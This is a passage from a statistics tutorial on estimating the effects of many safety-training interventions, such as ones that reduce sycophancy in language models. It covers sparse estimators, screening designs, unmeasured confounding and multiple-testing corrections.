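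The symbol ψ_a denotes the effect of option a, measured from a common baseline ψ₀. Effects are exactly sparse if at most s of them differ from zero. They are approximately sparse if their absolute sizes add up to at most s, so every intervention can have an effect as long as most effects are very small. If five interventions each lower the rate by six points and the other 95 do nothing, the effects are exactly sparse with s = 5. If the other 95 instead each shift the rate by a tenth of a point, exact sparsity doesn't hold for any s below 100, although a developer would hardly notice the difference.

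If the team compares 100 arms of ten runs each with a single control arm of ten runs, any error in the control arm's mean shifts all 100 estimates together. That mean has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If most interventions do nothing, the median of all the arm means is a better baseline, with a standard error of about 0.16 points. However, it would hide any effect that most of the interventions share, such as the effect of fine-tuning on any extra data.

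### How the sparse estimator works

For studies with one intervention per run, Kramer and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Split the runs at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, fit a model of the outcome, μ̂_a(x), and a model of the assignment, π̂_a(x), for every option a.
3. In the second half, calculate a doubly robust score for every run and every option. They call it a pseudo-outcome, because it stands in for a potential outcome that nobody observed:

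   φ_a = 1(A = a) × (Y − μ̂_a(X)) / π̂_a(X) + μ̂_a(X) − ψ₀

Here 1(A = a) is 1 if the run received option a and 0 otherwise. If the fitted models are correct, the average of φ_a is the effect ψ_a.
4. The team regresses the pseudo-outcomes on indicators for the options, with a constraint that keeps the effects sparse. The lasso limits the sum of their absolute values, while best subset selection limits how many can be nonzero. The team chooses the limit by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on runs that the fit did not use.

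When each run uses only one option, the lasso moves each option's average pseudo-outcome towards zero by a set amount, and sets it to zero if it would cross. Best subset selection keeps the largest estimates at full size and discards the rest. In a randomised study without covariates, the average pseudo-outcome is essentially the arm's mean minus the baseline, so the whole procedure amounts to thresholding the arm means.

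Under exact sparsity, Kramer and colleagues show that the average squared error is at most a constant times

s × log k / n + (s/k) × (δ × ε)²

where δ is the relative error of the assignment model and ε the error of the outcome model. The guarantee requires that all options be roughly equally common, that outcomes be bounded, and that no estimated propensity be far below the option's actual share of the runs. It also requires n to be larger than some multiple of k × log k. An archive will often break the condition on equal use, because engineers apply some interventions constantly and others once.

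In a randomised study the team knows the propensities, so δ is zero and only the s × log k / n term remains. In an archive, δ can be large because propensities are small. With 100 options, a typical propensity is 1 per cent, so an error of half a percentage point is half of the true value.

With k = 100, n = 1,000 and s = 5, the limit without sparsity is k/n = 0.10, and the sparse bound is 5 × 4.6 / 1,000, or about 0.023. Both expressions leave out constants, so the ratio of four is only approximate. In the sparse bound, n counts only the second half of the data, so a team with 1,000 runs in total has n = 500 and a bound of about 0.046, unless it swaps the halves and averages the results. The sparse bound's advantage disappears once about 22 of the 100 interventions work, because 22 × 4.6 is more than 100.

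If effects are only approximately sparse, the guarantee covers the lasso but not best subset selection, and the error bound falls more slowly as runs are added. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound, whereas under exact sparsity it divides the bound by four.

A calculation for the sycophancy example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that 100 interventions have ten runs each, that five of them lower the rate by six points and the rest do nothing, and that the team knows the baseline. Each arm's mean has a standard error of 1.26 points. The errors below are in squared percentage points:

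| Method | Average squared error, all 100 | Average squared error, the five that work | Useless interventions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arm means | 1.6 | 1.6 | all 95 |
| Lasso, moving estimates by 2.5 points | 0.4 | 8.0 | about 4 |
| Lasso, moving estimates by 3.8 points | 0.8 | 16.0 | about 0.2 |

The lasso is more accurate than the plain means on average only because it sets the estimated effects of most of the 95 useless interventions to zero. For the five that work, it is much less accurate. A small threshold gives a lower average error than a large one, but almost half of the interventions it shortlists are useless. A large threshold keeps useless interventions off the shortlist but greatly underestimates the effects of the interventions on it. Cross-validation selects the threshold that predicts best, so it tends to choose a small one.

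Kramer and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations of 100 options. Their thresholded estimator was more accurate than the ordinary doubly robust one at every level of nuisance error they tried when only two options had an effect, but slightly less accurate when all 100 did. Both simulations assigned options uniformly, and the covariate did not influence the outcome, so there was no confounding to remove. They plan to estimate the effects of North Carolina's public schools on test scores but have not yet published results.

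### Why sparsity stops helping when k reaches n

Suppose the team gives each of 96 interventions a single run. Even if none of them works, the best score will be about ten points below the baseline, because the lowest of 96 normal draws is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. An intervention that lowers the score by four points wouldn't stand out from the others. Knowing that only five interventions work wouldn't be enough to identify them.

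Estimating every effect as zero gives an average squared error of order s/k, because only s of the k estimates are wrong. The sparse bound, s × log k / n, is smaller only if k × log k is less than n. With 96 runs, this allows at most about 28 options, ignoring constants. Kramer and colleagues conclude that once k reaches n, no method has a better worst-case rate than estimating every effect as zero.

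Many training studies are easier than this worst case, though. The proof uses outcomes that are either 0 or 1, as if the team scored each run on one prompt. A sycophancy rate measured over 500 prompts is far less noisy, and an intervention that cut it from 30 to 5 per cent would be noticeable in a single run.

### Sparse effects with switches

With switches, k can exceed n. Kramer and colleagues assume that effects add up and prove a bound on the squared error of the predicted outcome that again starts with s × log k / n. The bound requires s⁴ × log k to be no larger than some multiple of n. This quantity is about 2,900 for five working interventions out of 100, and about 370 for three. Doubling the number of candidates from 100 to 200 raises it by 15 per cent, while doubling the number that work multiplies it by 16.

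The same rate holds for continuous doses, such as how much of each dataset to add. This version doesn't need the condition on s⁴, but it needs every combination of doses to be reasonably likely, which rules out using old training recipes that all resemble each other.

The two-stage procedure has a weakness when there are many on-off switches. It uses a second-half run's outcome only if the first half contains a run with the same combination of switch settings. With 15 switches set by coin flip and 48 runs in each half, the chance of that is about 0.15 per cent for any given run, so the result depends almost entirely on the outcome model from the first half. If the team assigned the switches at random, it can skip the pseudo-outcomes and fit an ordinary lasso of the sycophancy rate on the switches.

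### Confidence intervals after a lasso

A lasso estimate needs a different kind of confidence interval from an ordinary regression estimate. In the example with 100 arms and a threshold of 2.5 points, the lasso estimate for an intervention that removes six points averages −3.5. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of that estimate would contain the true effect only about 48 per cent of the time, instead of 95 per cent.

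Refitting an ordinary regression to the selected interventions doesn't solve the problem. An intervention with no effect is selected only if its arm mean is more than 2.5 points from the baseline, which is about two standard errors. Every selected intervention with no effect would therefore have a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero.

The debiased lasso corrects the shrinkage by adding back what the lasso left unexplained. For switch j, the team uses a second lasso to predict the setting of j from the settings of all the other switches. Let x_ij be the setting of switch j in run i, z_ij the part of it that this second lasso fails to predict, and e_ij the outcome of run i minus the first lasso's prediction. Since the outcome residual is the same for every switch, write it simply as e_i. The corrected coefficient is

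b_j = lasso coefficient + (Σ z_ij × e_i) / (Σ z_ij × x_ij)

This resembles the residual regression in double machine learning, with the other interventions as covariates. The corrected coefficient is approximately normal around the true value, with standard error σ × √(Σ z_ij²) / |Σ z_ij × x_ij|, so the usual confidence interval applies. The standard theory requires s to be well below √n / log k. With 100 candidate interventions, √n / log k is about 7 for 1,000 runs and about 2 for 96 runs.

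If the design is balanced, the other switches can't predict switch j, and the correction returns the ordinary difference between runs with j on and runs with j off. With separate arms, it returns the arm mean. Sparsity can therefore help the team pick a shortlist, but in these designs it doesn't narrow the interval for any single effect. The correction is more useful when there are more switches than runs and an ordinary regression has no unique solution. Kramer and colleagues leave confidence intervals for their own estimators to future work.

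### Designs with more candidates than runs

Statisticians call a design supersaturated if it has too few runs to estimate the average and all the main effects. Its columns can't all be balanced against each other. A result called the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest correlation between any two of p columns in n runs:

√((p − n) / (n × (p − 1)))

With 100 interventions in 48 runs, the correlation between two interventions is typically about 0.10. If one intervention removes four points, another that has a correlation of 0.10 with it will seem to remove 0.4 points in a simple comparison, even if it does nothing. That is small compared with the standard error of a single effect, which is 1.2 points, but the distortions accumulate. If the correlations are this size and have random signs, five working interventions of four points each typically distort every other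 estimate by 0.9 points, and 30 distort it by 2.3. The lasso can remove the distortion if it identifies the few interventions responsible, but it can't separate the effects of 30 in 48 runs.

In *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025) simulated supersaturated designs with 12 to 18 runs and 22 to 26 factors, three to nine of them active. Every method found the largest share of the active factors when only three were active. The share fell when four or six were active, even though each simulated effect was larger in those cases. The share was lowest in the design with 12 runs and 26 factors.

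The results also depended on the analysis method. Of the methods compared, the lasso with its penalty set by leave-one-out cross-validation found the largest number of active factors but also gave the most false positives. The lasso with cross-validation leaving out a fifth of the runs at a time found the fewest active factors. Weese and colleagues favour two alternatives for these designs. One is best subset selection, with the number of factors chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation. The other drops factors with small lasso estimates, fits an ordinary regression to the rest, and sets the penalty with a criterion that favours smaller models.

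### Screening in rounds

A team that can wait for results between batches doesn't have to commit all its runs at once. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, propose this procedure:

1. Train a batch of runs, for instance half as many as there are candidates, with the candidates switched on and off in a supersaturated design.
2. Fit a lasso to all the runs so far, with a separate baseline for each batch in case conditions have changed.
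3. Rank the candidates by the size of their estimates, find the largest gap in the ranking, and fix every candidate above it at its better setting for good.
4. Drop the weakest of the others.
5. Repeat with the candidates that remain, and stop when a round fixes nothing new.

In one simulated example with 80 candidates and five active factors, the first round took 40 runs, fixed two factors and dropped 64. The next two rounds took seven and two runs, and the procedure ended with exactly the five active factors. Later rounds estimate each effect with the previously fixed factors switched on, which suits a developer who plans to ship them together but changes the estimand between rounds.

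Han and colleagues compared their method with a single lasso on the same number of runs. The table gives their results for 80 candidates. F1 is twice the number of correct selections divided by the sum of the number of selected factors and the number of active factors, so a perfect shortlist scores 1.

| Active factors | Selected, in rounds | Selected, single lasso | F1 in rounds, strong effects | F1 single lasso, strong effects | F1 in rounds, weak effects | F1 single lasso, weak effects |
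|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 | 17.6 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 22.8 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With strong effects, screening in rounds shortlisted about six factors however many were active. The F1 scores imply that it found nearly all the active factors when there were four, but only about five when there were twelve, so a short list isn't evidence that few interventions work. The single lasso found between seven and eight of the same twelve, but also selected about 16 factors that did nothing.

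The simulated effects were also large. The most powerful factor changed the outcome by eight times the standard deviation of a run's random error when effects were strong, and by four times when they were weak. In the sycophancy example, those would be changes of 32 and 16 points. With five active factors and weak effects, screening in rounds still missed 43 per cent of the active factors, and the single lasso missed 25 per cent. A team looking for effects of four points should expect to miss more.

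Han and colleagues also hid the eight inputs of a standard formula for groundwater flow among 72 inputs that did nothing. Their method picked four of the eight real inputs at least 90 per cent of the time and another one 43 per cent of the time. It picked the other three, which have weak effects, about as rarely as the inputs that did nothing. The single lasso picked these three more often, but it picked the inputs that did nothing just as often as it picked them. In a safety study, an intervention with a small harmful side effect would look much like these weak inputs.

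### Bayesian screening

A Bayesian analysis gives each intervention a probability of being active. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a spike-and-slab prior, in which active effects come from a wide normal distribution around zero and inactive effects come from a very narrow one. The share of active factors is also uncertain and has its own prior.

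They also assume that two factors can interact only if both have main effects, a rule called strong heredity. For 15 factors and their 105 pairwise interactions, this reduces the number of possible sets of active effects from 2¹²⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁵. The rule is wrong when an intervention lowers sycophancy by two points with another intervention on and raises it by two points with the other off, because the two interact even though the first has an average effect of zero.

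Lejeune Herman and colleagues use a neural network to choose each run's settings based on the results so far. They train it beforehand on simulated experiments to pick runs that reveal which factors are active. In their simulations, the method did at least as well as the best non-adaptive Bayesian alternative, with the largest gains when there were few runs for the number of factors. But each run must finish before the next can be chosen, so 48 one-day training runs would take seven weeks. With settings fixed in advance, a team with enough hardware could train all 48 at once.

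The estimated probability that an intervention works can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the team measures a reduction of two points with a standard error of 0.82, and assumes that the effects of working interventions have a standard deviation of four points around zero. The probability that this intervention works is about 16 per cent if the team believed beforehand that one intervention in 20 works, and about 64 per cent if it believed that one in three does. Fifteen interventions provide little evidence about which belief is right, so the team should report the result under both.

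### Do safety interventions have sparse effects?

There is very little direct evidence on sparsity because published factorial experiments on safety training are lacking. The best argument for sparsity is that a long list of speculative ideas usually contains many that don't work. Some fine-tuning results also suggest it, such as the near-zero average shift across the control models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changes to the data and recipe also affected accuracy less than the choice of seed did, but effects smaller than the noise need not be zero.

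Exact sparsity is hard to believe for neural networks. Every change to the training data changes the same weights, and it can affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change. For example, style training made a Korean model's answers more stereotyped. Teams also choose which interventions to test, so a list of safety interventions that each worked in a paper may contain few useless ones, as Sengupta's list of published improvements did.

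Small effects can also add up. Suppose a developer makes 15 adjustments that each raise sycophancy by 0.8 points, for a total of 12 points. In the 96-run study with switches, a lasso with a threshold of two standard errors would keep only about two of them and shrink those towards zero, so the study would detect almost none of the increase. The GPT-4o update may have been a case like this.

Approximate sparsity is therefore a reasonable assumption when a study tries many untested ideas and measures one narrow outcome, but a poor one when it tries a few proven methods or measures a broad outcome that almost any change to training could affect.

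A team can partly check the sparsity assumption with its own data. If none of the 15 interventions worked, half of the estimates in the switch design would be within 0.55 points of zero. If a few had strong effects, the median absolute estimate should still be close to 0.55 points, with a few estimates much larger. A median of 1.5 points would mean that many interventions have an effect. The team needs to estimate the noise from repeated runs for this check, because Lenth's method itself assumes sparsity.

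Another check is to compare the lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks all effects but sets none to zero. If ridge regression predicts held-out runs clearly better, the effects are probably not sparse. The team can also add placebo switches, which have a column of settings in the design but change nothing in training. Placebos need no extra runs if the design has room for more columns. If the analysis selects placebos about as often as real candidates, its shortlist is mostly noise.

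Finally, the team can train some models with all the discarded interventions turned on and compare them with the control. If ten discarded interventions each raise sycophancy by half a point, the difference is five points, which is 3.5 standard errors with 16 runs in each group. Effects in opposite directions would cancel out, so this test can detect a harmful total effect but can't prove that each discarded intervention does nothing.

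## Dealing with confounders that were not measured

Double machine learning and the simpler adjustments can only account for confounders that somebody recorded. A team's overall care about safety is a confounder that is rarely logged. Careful engineers tend to use more safety interventions, and they also do other things that improve a model, such as reading samples of the training data.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 runs, half of them by careful engineers. Careful engineers use each of 15 interventions in 80 per cent of their runs, and the other engineers use each in 20 per cent. None of the interventions affects sycophancy, but the sycophancy rate averages 25 per cent for the careful engineers' models and 35 per cent for the others. Careful engineers did 80 per cent of the runs with a given intervention and 20 per cent of the runs without it, so the average rate is 27 per cent with the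 intervention and 33 per cent without it. Each intervention therefore appears to lower the rate by six percentage points.

A regression on all 15 interventions at once does better, because the other 14 switches partly reveal who trained the model. The apparent effect of each intervention falls to about one point. If runs by similar engineers have a standard deviation of 4 points, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.33 points, so most of the 15 would still look significant. The errors also add up, so a developer who adopted all 15 interventions on this evidence would expect the rate to fall by 15 points when it wouldn't fall at all.

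### Inferring care from the pattern of interventions

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed a method for such cases, which they call the deconfounder. A confounder that affects many causes makes them occur together, so the pattern of causes contains information about it. In their main example, a film's genre affects both which actors appear in it and how much money it earns. The method has three steps:

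1. Fit a factor model to the interventions, ignoring the outcome. The model gives each run a hidden value Z and assumes that, among runs with the same Z, the interventions are independent of each other.
2. Estimate Z for each run from the interventions it received. This estimate is the substitute confounder.
3. Adjust for the substitute confounder as if somebody had recorded it, for instance by adding it to the regression.

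In the archive, careful engineers use 12 of the 15 interventions on average and the others use three. A rule that attributes every run with eight or more interventions to a careful engineer is wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time. Adding this label to the regression brings all 15 estimates close to zero, their true value.

Wang and Blei recommend checking the factor model before using it. The analyst hides some of each run's interventions, predicts them from the rest, and compares the predictions with the hidden values. Wang and Blei treat a score above 0.1 on this check as satisfactory and 0.5 as ideal, but acknowledge that the threshold is subjective.

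The method still needs positivity and a record of every confounder that affects only one intervention. Wang and Blei argue that such confounders are unlikely in a genetic study with 100,000 variants, but more plausible when there are few causes. With 15 interventions, they are easy to imagine. For example, engineers might use the data filter mainly on projects with poor data, and we couldn't infer this from the other 14 switches.

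### Why the pattern is not enough

Hidden care might explain the archive, but the interventions might instead work only in combination, lowering the rate by ten points once at least eight are on. Runs with many interventions would then average 25 per cent and runs with few would average 35, as before. Adopting all 15 interventions would lower the rate by ten points if the combination is the explanation, but would achieve nothing if care is. To find out which is right, the team would need careful runs with few interventions, and the archive has almost none. Checking the factor model doesn't help, because both explanations imply the same pattern of interventions.

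*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) proves that this problem is general. When there is unmeasured confounding, the effects are not identified without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, even if the analyst knows exactly how the confounder relates to the interventions. If the analyst can infer the confounder exactly from the interventions, positivity fails, as it nearly does in the archive. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell how the outcome depends on the confounder among runs with the same interventions.

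The second case can leave a wide range of answers. Suppose half of all runs are careful, but 80 per cent of the runs with one recipe are careful, and a quarter of the models with that recipe fail a release test. If careful runs with the recipe fail at a rate of x per cent and the others with it at y per cent, then 0.8x + 0.2y must equal 25. The data fit both x = 6.25 and y = 100, and x = 31.25 and y = 0. If everyone used the recipe, the failure rate would be (x + y)/2, which could be anywhere from about 16 to 53 per cent.

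An ordinary estimation program would still return a single number. D'Amour fitted a model of this kind to 15,000 simulated observations with six causes, and found that a weak penalty term could push the estimate to any point in the range. A linear model doesn't necessarily help, since in D'Amour's linear example the same data were compatible with effects almost twice as large as the true ones and with effects in the opposite direction. Adding more causes may not narrow the range relative to the size of the effects.

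Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, object to the premise that a variable which makes the causes independent also removes confounding. Confounding depends on potential outcomes, most of which nobody observes, so no check on observed data can show that it has been removed. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) restates the premise as a claim about probabilities alone and argues that it is false.

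A factor model can miss an unmeasured confounder. Suppose engineers use exactly one of two data filters on difficult projects, and both or neither on easy ones, with all four combinations equally common. Each filter is then equally common on difficult and easy projects, and the two filters are uncorrelated, so the model detects no confounder. But comparing runs that used one filter with runs that used both also compares difficult projects with easy ones.

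The deconfounder can also fail if one intervention leads to another. Suppose the data filter removes many examples, and engineers add candid answers to replace them. To make the two interventions independent, the substitute confounder would have to capture how many examples the filter removed. If removing examples is also how the filter reduces sycophancy, adjusting for that number would hide the filter's effect.

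In a reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) denied that their work contained foundational errors but stressed that the deconfounder "is not a black-box solution to causal inference". Their results require a factor model that captures the distribution of the causes and pinpoints the substitute confounder. The second condition holds as the number of causes grows without limit while the confounder's dimension stays fixed.

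The critics have the stronger case, because pinpointing the confounder makes positivity fail. The method then depends on assumptions about the outcome. According to Ogburn and colleagues, Wang and Blei's main theorem holds only if the confounder is a label that sorts the runs into clusters and the effects are the same in every cluster. The archive meets both conditions if care is the explanation, which is why the deconfounder gave the right answer. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the approach can work in settings such as genetics, where shared ancestry affects all the genetic variants and the outcome.

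Later work uses additional information about the confounder. D'Amour suggests recording proxies, which are variables that the confounder affects but that have no causal link to the interventions or no causal link to the outcome. One proxy might be how thoroughly an engineer documented a run, since documentation reflects the engineer's care but doesn't change the model. When D'Amour added two proxies to the simulation, the penalty term hardly affected the estimates, but the estimates still varied considerably between samples. *Multiple Causes* (2019) argues that some causes can serve as proxies when estimating the effects of others.

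### Assuming that most interventions do nothing

Sparsity can also identify the effects. Shi, Kong and Wang (2025), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies*, assume that the interventions and the confounders have linear, additive effects on the outcome. The coefficients from a regression on all p interventions are then

ξ = β + γδ

Here β is the list of true effects and γδ is the confounding term. The team can estimate γ from how the interventions occur together, but it doesn't know δ, the effect of the q hidden confounders on behaviour. Each value of δ gives a different β that fits the data equally well. Shi and colleagues choose the δ that leaves the fewest nonzero effects in β.

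In one example, a hidden confounder affects five interventions equally (equal loadings), so the confounding term is the same for each. Effects are in standard deviations of a run's score, and positive numbers are improvements. The regression estimates are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5).

| Confounding term | Implied true effects | Interventions that work or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 5 |
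| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | −2, −2, −2, 0, −2 | 4 |

Any other value leaves five nonzero effects. In the sparsest solution, the fourth intervention has an effect of 2 and the others have no effect.

This solution is guaranteed to be the true one if at most (p − q)/2 interventions have an effect, which here means two. Suppose two different solutions each had at most two nonzero effects. At least one of the five interventions would then have no effect in either solution. Its regression coefficient would be due entirely to confounding in both, so both would have the same confounding term and therefore the same effects, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. With more confounders, the same argument needs q interventions that have no effect in either solution, and a γ in which any q rows are enough to determine δ.

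If too many interventions work, the sparsest solution can be badly wrong. Suppose three of the five interventions each have a true effect of 0.5 and nothing is confounded. The regression correctly gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). But subtracting a confounding term of 0.5 from each coefficient gives effects of (0, 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5), which has only two nonzero entries. Choosing the sparsest solution would therefore lead to the conclusion that the three useful interventions do nothing and the two useless ones do harm. Both solutions fit the regression output exactly, so the output can't be used to detect the error.

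Miao, Hu, Ogburn and Zhou had already proved the (p − q)/2 condition in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*. Their "null treatments" method chooses the δ that minimizes the median squared difference between ξ and γδ, which works because the difference should be zero for most interventions. However, Shi and colleagues point out that this estimator is guaranteed to work only if at most ⌊p/2⌋ − q + 1 interventions have an effect, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down.

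Shi and colleagues compared both methods with plain regression in 1,000 simulated studies for each number of active treatments. Each study had 13 treatments, three hidden confounders and 1,000 observations, and every active treatment had an effect of 1. The guarantee covers up to five active treatments for their method and four for the null treatments method. In the simulations, each method also worked with one more active treatment than its guarantee covers.

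Once more than six treatments were active, both methods did worse than plain regression. With eight active treatments, some estimates from Shi and colleagues' method were off by more than 5, while plain regression's errors stayed below 1. Both methods also became much less accurate when they assumed four confounders instead of three, but assuming two reduced accuracy less. They recommend repeating the analysis with different numbers of confounders.

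They also simulated 300 observations of 300 to 1,000 treatments, of which five had an effect. Their method and the ordinary lasso both found nearly all five, but the lasso also selected between 9 and 22 per cent of the treatments that had no effect, while their method selected almost none. The deconfounder was only slightly more accurate than the lasso.

In the archive of 1,000 runs, the sparsest solution is that none of the 15 interventions works, which is correct. But if each intervention instead lowered the rate by one point and care had no effect of its own, the regression coefficients would be almost the same. The sparsest solution would still be that none of the interventions works, and a developer who relied on it would give up a 15-point reduction.

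### Where on/off training choices strain the assumptions

Shi and colleagues' model treats each intervention as a sum of the confounders' influence and independent noise. This is only an approximation when an intervention is either on or off, because the probability of using it can't go below 0 or above 1. If engineers differ in how careful they are, the most careful ones will use some interventions in every run, and extra care can only change their use of the others. One confounder can then look like two in the factor model, which lowers the number of interventions that are allowed to have an effect. Interventions that these engineers always use also violate positivity.

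The interventions are probably not independent given the confounder, either. Engineers often copy a whole recipe from an earlier project, so some interventions appear together for reasons unrelated to care. Other interventions, such as deleting flattering examples and rewriting them, exclude each other. Either pattern may appear in a factor model as an additional confounder. Shi and colleagues' method tolerated some correlation of this kind in simulations with hundreds of treatments, but a team with 15 interventions can't assume it will do the same for them.

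The basic version of the method also requires that the hidden confounders influence the use of every intervention. If two of the 15 interventions are company policy and engineers use them equally often however careful they are, the limit on working interventions falls from seven to six. The linear outcome model is another problem because it rules out interactions, such as an intervention working better when careful engineers use it.

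Sparsity itself is also doubtful in an archive, because engineers tend to keep using what seemed to work.

### How strong would the hidden confounder have to be?

A team can use sensitivity analysis to report how its conclusion changes with different values for the confounding, instead of choosing one value. In *Comment* (2019), a later discussion of the deconfounder, D'Amour sees more promise in using the idea this way than in using it to produce a single estimate. Wang (2020) explains in *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models* that the data may limit an effect to a range even when they can't identify its exact value, but collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily shrink the range.

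In the simplest version, the bias from hidden care equals its effect on the rate times the difference in the share of careful runs between the two groups. Suppose that in another archive, 100 runs with an intervention have a rate four points lower than 100 runs without it. The standard error is 0.57 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.9 to 5.1. If the effect of care is ten points, a difference of 29 percentage points in the share of careful runs would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to zero. The team can then ask whether its engineers plausibly differed that much.

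*Valid causal inference with unobserved confounding in high-dimensional settings* (Moosavi, Gorbach and de Luna, 2025) extends this approach to a single intervention with many recorded covariates. It describes the hidden confounding by one number, ρ, which is the correlation between what the covariates leave unexplained in the outcome and what they leave unexplained in the tendency to receive the intervention. The bias of a doubly robust estimate is then proportional to ρ. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for each plausible ρ and reports the range that covers them all.

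In the archive of 200 runs, with no covariates and the same ρ with and without the intervention, the bias is about 6.4 × ρ points, or slightly more when ρ is large. The interval reaches zero when ρ is about 0.43. Care could produce a ρ that large by itself if its correlation with each of the outcome and the tendency to use the intervention were about 0.66 (0.66² ≈ 0.43), which is strong but possible.

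In simulations with 500 to 1,500 observations, Moosavi and colleagues' intervals contained the true value 91 to 95 per cent of the time when ρ was between 0.3 and 0.6, and 82 to 87 per cent of the time when it was 0.8. These figures apply only when the analyst uses the correct ρ. The team cannot calculate ρ, so the reliability of the result depends on how well they can justify the range of values they use.

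### Using environments as instruments

Sometimes part of the variation in interventions is unrelated to how careful the engineers are. Suppose a company trains on 40 computing clusters, each with its own default settings, and a scheduler sends every job to whichever cluster is free. One cluster uses the data filter in 70 per cent of its runs and another in 30 per cent. If the filter lowers the rate by five points, the first cluster's average will be two points lower than the second's. Careful engineers may use the filter more often on both clusters, but both have the same mix of engineers, so differences in care don't bias the comparison.

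The cluster is an instrument here, which means it affects which interventions a run receives but has no other connection with the outcome. *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach with many environments. In the simplest version, the analyst averages the interventions and the outcome within each environment, then regresses the average outcomes on the average interventions. The interventions and the outcome don't have to be measured on the same runs, so a company could use clusters where it has configuration logs for some runs and safety scores for others.

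The choice of environment matters because if the environments are teams, and some teams are more careful than others, the comparison still contains the confounding it was supposed to remove. A cluster also stops being a valid instrument if it affects behaviour other than through the interventions, such as by using a different version of the training software.

To separate the effects of 15 interventions, the team needs at least 15 environments with sufficiently different mixes of interventions. If the team can assume that at most three interventions work, six environments may be enough, because the minimum is then twice the number of working interventions.

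Having only a few runs per environment biases the estimate, even when there are many environments. Suppose the share of runs that use the filter varies between environments with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around one half. With five runs per environment, about half of the variation in the measured shares is due to chance. If the interventions and outcomes come from the same runs, about half of the confounding within environments remains in the estimate. If they come from different runs, the estimated effect shrinks to about half of its true size.

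Schur and colleagues' estimator, SplitUP, corrects the shrinkage when the data come from different runs. An ordinary regression squares each environment's average, which also squares its chance error. SplitUP divides each environment's runs into two groups and multiplies one group's average by the other's. The two errors are independent, so their product averages to zero. In synthetic experiments with many environments and few observations in each, SplitUP was the only method tested whose error kept falling towards zero as the data grew. With few environments and many observations in each, the correction was unnecessary and made the estimates slightly noisier.

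### When a small experiment is the better answer

With 40 clusters of 25 runs each, the cluster comparison estimates the filter's effect with a standard error of about 0.9 points, if engineers differ in care as they did in the first archive. The 96-run factorial design uses about a tenth as many runs and estimates each of its 15 main effects with a standard error of 0.82 points. Its estimates do not depend on assumptions about care, sparsity or the scheduler. If the team can do those 96 runs, it should normally do the experiment and use the archive to choose which interventions to include.

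Archives are more useful when nobody can repeat the training, as with models that other companies released, or when a run at the relevant scale costs too much. They can also be enough when an effect is too large for any plausible confounder to explain.

Even a very small experiment can test estimates from an archive. In the archive of 1,000 runs, the regression predicts that all 15 interventions together will lower the sycophancy rate by 15 points. The team could train five models with all 15 interventions and five with none. The difference in sycophancy rate between the two groups would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so if the true effect were zero, the result would clearly contradict the prediction.

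The same ten runs could also correct the individual estimates. If one confounder adds the same bias to each coefficient and the interventions' effects are additive, the team can divide the gap between the predicted and measured effects of the whole package by 15 and subtract the result from each estimate. The uncertainty in this correction is one fifteenth of the uncertainty in the gap, or about 0.17 points. If the biases differ between interventions, or the interventions interact, the experiment would still show that the prediction was wrong, but the team couldn't tell how much of the error came from each intervention.

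## Testing many effects without too many false positives

If none of the 15 interventions works, a team that tests each one at the usual threshold of 0.05 will still probably find at least one that appears to work. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 15 avoid one is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is 54 per cent. With 50 ineffective interventions, it would be 92 per cent.

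A correction for multiple testing makes the threshold stricter. How much stricter depends on which kind of error the team wants to limit.

### Two error rates

Let R be the number of interventions that the team declares effective, and V the number of those that actually do nothing. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting a different quantity:

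FDR = E[V / R], where V / R counts as 0 if R is 0

If the team declares five interventions effective and one of them does nothing, the share of false discoveries (V/R) is 20 per cent. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many repetitions of the whole study. If no intervention works, every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false discovery. If some interventions work, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a team that limits only this rate can use a more lenient threshold.

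Controlling the false discovery rate limits only the average share of false positives among reported effects, so the share in a single study can be much higher. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* notes that the number of false positives can also vary widely under this approach. As a compromise, it suggests limiting the probability of k or more false positives. A team that can tolerate one false positive but not two would set k to 2, which lets it double its strictest p-value threshold.

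### Three corrections applied to the same results

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 tests each p-value must be at most 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, to count as significant. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive, is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false positive probabilities. It is therefore at most 15 × 0.05/15, or 0.05, however the tests are related.

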